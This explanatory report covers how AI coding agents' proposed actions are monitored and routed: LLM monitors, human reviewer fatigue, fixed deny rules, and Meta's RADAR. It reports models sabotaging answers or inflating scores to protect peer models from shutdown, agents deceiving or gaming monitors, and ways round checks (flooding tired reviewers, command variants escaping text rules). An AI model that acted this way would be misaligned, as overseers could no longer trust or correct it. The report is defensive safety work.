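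A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in three quarters of calls, mostly because it refused. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges mostly declined, though Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls. These results favor asking monitors of agent actions narrow questions and letting them answer "cannot judge", with that answer flagged to the reviewer.

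In other experiments, reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, for instance by deliberately putting errors in its answers. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, lists inflating scores as one way models protect others from being shut down. The cause is uncertain. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that there may be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", and reports that the models may also be imitating patterns in human data. These scenarios differ greatly from an approval prompt, because blocking one command doesn't shut the agent down.

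A monitor can appear to collude with an agent without intending to. Khullar and colleagues point out that their lenient monitors failed in much the same way as colluding ones would, although the models were very unlikely to be scheming. A monitor's approval of a bad patch from another copy of the same model is therefore weak evidence of intent. It would be better evidence if the monitor changed its verdict when only the consequences of that verdict changed.

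A scheming agent may not need the monitor to collude, because it can deceive an honest one, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against this. OpenAI watches for Codex trying to game the monitor and stops a run after repeated denials, but these measures work only if the agent does something that looks wrong. In trusted monitoring, an approach from AI control research, a weaker model that is believed not to scheme watches a stronger one that might. This gives up some of the monitor's ability in exchange for more confidence that it is not scheming.

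### Making the checks more independent

The most obvious way to reduce shared failures is to use a monitor from a different model family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two checks by Opus 4.6, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One check by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

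Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two checks by GPT-5.4 did. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model checking in a new session. Song had only transcribed records of the same-model checks, not the raw output, so the comparison is less reliable than it looks from the numbers.

Choosing a monitor from a different company is a poor way to ensure that it fails independently of the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. It cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent, and the choice of models mattered more than the prompts. A developer would do better to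 test each candidate monitor on the agent's harmful proposals and choose the one that misses the fewest.

Restricting what the monitor sees can keep the agent's framing from influencing the verdict, which is why Anthropic withholds the agent's prose, but it can't remove a mistaken belief that the monitor already holds. The effect depends on what the developer removes. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the best judge without the source document scored 0.587 for balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the document scored 0.775. In another test, removing the question raised the score from 0.645 to 0.790. Song found small gains for two weaker models and none for GPT-5.4 when the checker didn't see the original request, but didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. A monitor of agent actions would lose more without the request, because it couldn't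 check whether the user had asked for the action.

Fixed rules are the easiest way to add a check that fails differently. A rule that flags every `git reset --hard` works even if the agent and the monitor both wrongly infer that the programmer has committed her edits, and it can't deliberately misreport. It covers only the dangers someone thought to write down, so it can't replace the monitor model. For the reason Liu and Gao's results suggest, the rule's flag should stay independent of the model's judgment, and the model should not treat the absence of a match as evidence of safety.

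A person can also audit a sample of the proposals that nobody flagged. Only this response can reveal a blind spot shared by every automated check, but it takes a lot of work when harm is rare. In the earlier example with *s* at 50%, about 30 harms are hidden among roughly 9,900 unflagged proposals. A random sample of 200 has a 45% chance of containing at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 1,000.

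Sampling risky categories more heavily would require fewer checks. If 1,000 of the unflagged proposals were irreversible or privileged and contained 25 of the 30 harms, about 120 checks within that group would give the same 95% chance. The company would still need some checks drawn at random from all unflagged proposals, because the categories could leave out a kind of harm that nobody had considered.

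The auditor must also recognize the harm, and Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed. But unlike those testers, an auditor has no agent waiting for an answer and can see what the command did. If it was a `git reset --hard`, she can ask the programmer whether it erased any work.

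## Which flags should a person see, and which should the system settle?

Whether to show a reviewer a flag depends on how likely she is to stop a harm and how much of her attention the flag takes. Someone has to set the level of risk above which a proposal goes to a person. Harmless prompts will tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives if that threshold is too low, and dangerous proposals will run without anyone seeing them if it is too high.

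Turan puts a price on each outcome, with one needless interruption as the unit:

| What the action really is | Cost of running it unseen | Cost of asking a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Acceptable with approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Suppose a proposal has a probability *p* of belonging in the last row and is otherwise safe. Running it unseen costs 50*p* on average and asking costs 1, so asking is cheaper once *p* exceeds 2%. This assumes that the person always answers correctly. If she refuses only a share *h* of the proposals that deserve it, the break-even point rises:

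```
ask if p > 1 / (50 × h)
```

At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, asking the reviewer is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 15%. But a proposal with a 10% chance of disaster is still too risky to run without review. If the reviewer is that unreliable, it may be better for the monitor to refuse the proposal without asking her. Turan chose the weight of 50 for a disaster, and halving it would double both break-even points.

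### A reviewer who tires

Turan also simulates a reviewer who gets worse as she works through 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous. With *n* as the number of the current review and *C* as her capacity:

```
catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
```

With a capacity of 25, she catches every danger in her first 25 reviews. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. Turan varied the share of actions that the monitor passes to her, which he calls the escalation rate:

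| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At capacity 25, the best policy sends the reviewer 80 actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, or about 35. If she has to review all 125, she catches 20% of the dangerous actions among the last 60, and 57% of all the dangerous actions get through, or about 47.

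Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, and he describes the result as a consequence of that assumption. His hypothetical reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The hypothetical reviewer also never recovers, whereas people do after a rest. Turan assigned the labels himself, and his three model reviewers agreed only moderately on them (a kappa of 0.52). The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many prompts a real person can handle.

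Asking less often helps only if the monitor can pick out actions that are mostly safe. Reviewer fatigue alone would not make it help. Even the exhausted reviewer catches one danger in five, so every extra review adds something. If the monitor picked 80 actions at random, about 59% of the dangers would get through, compared with 52% if she reviewed everything. (Both figures assume that the dangers are spread evenly through the queue, which is why the second is below Turan's 57%.)

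An attacker could tire the reviewer by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a monitor that escalates 88% of harmless actions sends the reviewer 44 out of 50. The malicious action is then the 45th review and gets through 40% of the time. If the monitor escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions to gain any advantage. The simulation seems to assume that the malicious action always reaches the reviewer, which becomes less certain as the escalation threshold rises.

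A company could measure its own reviewers' curve with planted test proposals. Mitchell and colleagues list some easier ways to tell that a reviewer has stopped reviewing. She may spend less time per decision while her approval rate stays the same, spend no more time on complex actions than on simple ones, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Her capacity may also change from hour to hour. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes an alert threshold that changes with the workload of a sailor who watches a submarine's computer network alongside its combat systems. The system would estimate the workload from what the submarine is doing, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby. It would hold back low-value alerts when the workload was high, but lower the threshold whenever open communication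 links made an intrusion more likely. It would also record every alert it settled alone and occasionally force a review to keep the sailor in practice. Nobody has tested the design. The number of agents a programmer is running at once might give a similar estimate of her workload.

### Letting the monitor settle routine proposals

People who get too many prompts often stop reviewing them, so without an automated check, an agent's actions may go unchecked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

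The monitor also caught far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment than people did. Claude Code began switching to auto mode as its default on August 14, 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about three customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

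Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their illustrative snapshot, Auto-review denied seven of the 720 requests that would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to read each one, and these three are more likely to matter than a random prompt.

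However, these figures measure interruptions, not harm. The monitor approved 713 requests that ran without a person reviewing them first, and in the test by Ji and colleagues, Claude Code's classifier stopped fewer than one in five of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. The case for letting the monitor decide is therefore strongest when the danger is visible in the proposed action itself, and weaker when it depends on what the user meant.

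### Keeping the person for high stakes

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Vorwerck describes heavy users of auto mode who review some actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. At the self-driving company Nuro, Kai Zhou checks the agent's reviews of his colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common such habits are.

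One reason to keep a person in the approval process is that sometimes only she knows a fact that should decide whether an action goes ahead. Suppose a user asked the agent last week to apply a database migration, which changes how a database stores its records. The migration may be correct and authorized but still do serious damage today because a colleague is in the middle of a backup. If nobody wrote that down, a monitor can't detect the backup from the session.

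The other reason is that someone has to answer for the decision. As Kunsman puts it, "you're still responsible for what happens." This is a good argument for giving people the choice, but it doesn't show that they will choose well. In Mosier and colleagues' flight simulations, holding pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. A reviewer who approves a migration by reflex at her fifty-first prompt can be held responsible, but her approval doesn't make the migration any safer. Reserving a person's attention for high-stakes decisions therefore works only if something else settles most of the other proposals.

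Turan would let the user choose which kinds of decision to hand over, based on the monitor's measured performance on each, and take them back at any time. The user might delegate package installs but still decide on every message to a customer.

### Relying on fixed limits

A model's verdict is never a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user had not authorized. They are fixing these cases but do not expect this kind of system to provide "deterministic guarantees". A 99% catch rate is not enough for a harm that must never happen, particularly if an attacker is looking for the 1% that the system misses.

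Claude Code's documentation illustrates the difference. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes, even those it would normally allow. But it finds this instruction by rereading the conversation at each check. Long sessions are periodically shortened to save space, and if that removes the message, the boundary can disappear. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching commands in every mode, even with permission checks switched off. Vorwerck reports that Nuro's engineers use such rules against recursive deletes.

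Anthropic calls the classifier's absolute blocks "hard denies". They take effect only if the classifier recognizes that an action belongs in a blocked category, so they are not strictly fixed limits.

Fixed limits are inflexible, and someone has to maintain them. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Rules that match command text also miss variants such as `git -C <dir> push`.

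A fixed limit can contain a monitor's mistakes. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no network access. When a command needs access, the agent lists the hosts, and the classifier judges the list together with the command. Approval opens only those hosts, and only for that command. If the classifier wrongly approves a command, the damage is limited to what the command can do with the listed hosts.

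### Routing five proposals

These three approaches suit different proposals, so a system can use all of them. In Claude Code, for example, a user in auto mode can still write an ask rule, which brings up a prompt for the commands it matches. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products only let the user allow or deny an action, while administrators of the code editor Cursor can also choose to warn the user or require a further approval step.

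A three-way system could run a proposal, show it to the reviewer with a flag, or refuse it. The table compares a reasonable choice for five invented proposals with what Claude Code's auto mode would probably do under its default rules:

| Proposal | What the monitor knows | Reasonable route | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | A routine test run inside the project | Run | Runs |
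| `git reset --hard`, after "clean up the branch" | Three files have edits that Git has not stored | Show: "irreversible" | Blocks |
| Apply a migration to the production database | The user asked for this exact migration | Show: "production, hard to undo" | May run, because the user named it |
| Send `.env` to an outside address | The file holds passwords, and the user never mentioned the address | Refuse | Blocks, whatever the user says |
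| `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"` | Nothing in the session says which folder the variable stands for | Look up the folder, or show: "unknown" | Blocks until the agent or user gives the exact path |

The test run can go ahead without review. The system should block the action involving the passwords without asking anyone, because a tired reviewer might approve it. The migration should go to the reviewer even though she asked for it, because she may have learned something since then and a mistake would do serious damage.

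The system could reasonably either refuse the reset or show the flag to the programmer. Refusing does little harm, because the agent can look for a safer way to clean up and the programmer can always type the command herself. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. Showing the flag is better if she is at her desk, since she can say at once whether she wanted to lose the edits. But people also leave agents running unattended. Zhou started one at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m., and showing a flag during such a run means waiting until morning for an answer. The system might therefore show her the flag during the day, but refuse the reset at night and leave her a note.

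### When the monitor lacks evidence

If the monitor can't tell which folder `$BUILD_DIR` stands for, calling the command "safe" or "dangerous" would claim knowledge it doesn't have. The lineage monitor built by Hossain and colleagues returns "unknown" in such cases. In their test, it did so for 6 of the 120 violations and 2 of the 120 harmless proposals. If those rates held where only 1% of proposals were violations, the three verdicts would mean very different things:

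| Verdict | Share of such proposals that would be violations |
|---|---|
| Allowed | 0.06% |
| Unknown | 3% |
| Violation | 18% |

The middle figure is very rough because it is based on only eight unknowns. Still, treating unknowns as allowed would hide a group of proposals that is much riskier than the rest, while treating them as violations would make the alarms less precise. A separate label also lets the reviewer see what kind of help the system needs. She can answer a specific question, such as "Which folder is this?", more easily than she can judge whether an action is dangerous.

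Blocking every unknown also stops some legitimate work. In Hossain and colleagues' test with gaps in the log, the agent completed 76.7% of its legitimate tasks with the monitor and 86.7% without it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's classifier similarly blocks code pushes to company repositories and writes to team cloud storage that it doesn't recognize, until someone lists the destination as trusted.

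Claude Code handles different kinds of missing evidence differently. The classifier doesn't block an action just because a repository's visibility is unknown, but it does block a forced recursive delete when it can't determine the target. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Anthropic's choices make sense if the acceptable level of uncertainty depends on the possible harm, since a wrong delete can destroy an entire folder.

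Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to the reviewer and stating what evidence is missing, because people are most useful where the monitor is unsure. The system should first try to fill the gap itself, for example by replacing `$BUILD_DIR` with the actual path. Sending every unknown to a person also creates a security problem, because an attacker who can create gaps in the record could turn a certain refusal into a question for a tired reviewer. For the most serious harms, such as uploading passwords, refusing is safer when evidence is missing.

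### Routing code changes at Meta

Meta already routes work by risk score on a large scale, but it routes finished code changes, called diffs, rather than commands. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffs per developer rose 51% in a year, with agentic AI accounting for more than 80% of the increase. Over the same period, the share of diffs that people reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, which approves some diffs automatically and leaves the rest to human reviewers.

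A diff first has to pass fixed rules, which exclude areas such as code covered by financial reporting law. A machine-learning model then ranks it by how likely it is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). The threshold is a percentile, so P5 admits only the 5% of diffs with the lowest risk. The default is P5 for diffs by people and P20 for most AI-written ones. Automated tasks with a good record get P50. To qualify at all, these tasks need 60 days without an incident and few reverts (changes that someone had to undo). Finally, a language model reads the code and has to place every change in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Approved diffs from automated sources wait for a set time before they take effect, so a person can still reject them.

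RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and put 331,720 into the codebase. The diffs it reviewed are reverted at a third of the rate of other diffs and cause production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Much of this gap would exist even if the automated review caught nothing, because RADAR selects low-risk diffs. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of all diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have an incident rate about 7% of the flagged group's, even before review.

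After Meta relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that the change did not make the code less safe, but they don't give the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates for the diffs that the new threshold let in. Judging the decision requires those separate rates, since many very safe diffs could hide a problem among the newly admitted ones. Other parts of the system may also have changed.

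The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so this presumably means that diffs reviewed by people took several times as long to close. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

A percentile threshold comes close to fixing how much people have to review. At P50, at least half of the diffs go to people, however many there are. But the threshold doesn't limit risk. If Meta recalculates the percentiles as new diffs arrive and the agents start writing riskier code, P50 will still admit the safer half, even if that half is more dangerous than before. Meta can undo most bad code changes, and it releases them in stages to catch problems early. An agent's `git reset --hard` takes effect at once, so a threshold that is safe for Meta's diffs could be much too loose for approval prompts.
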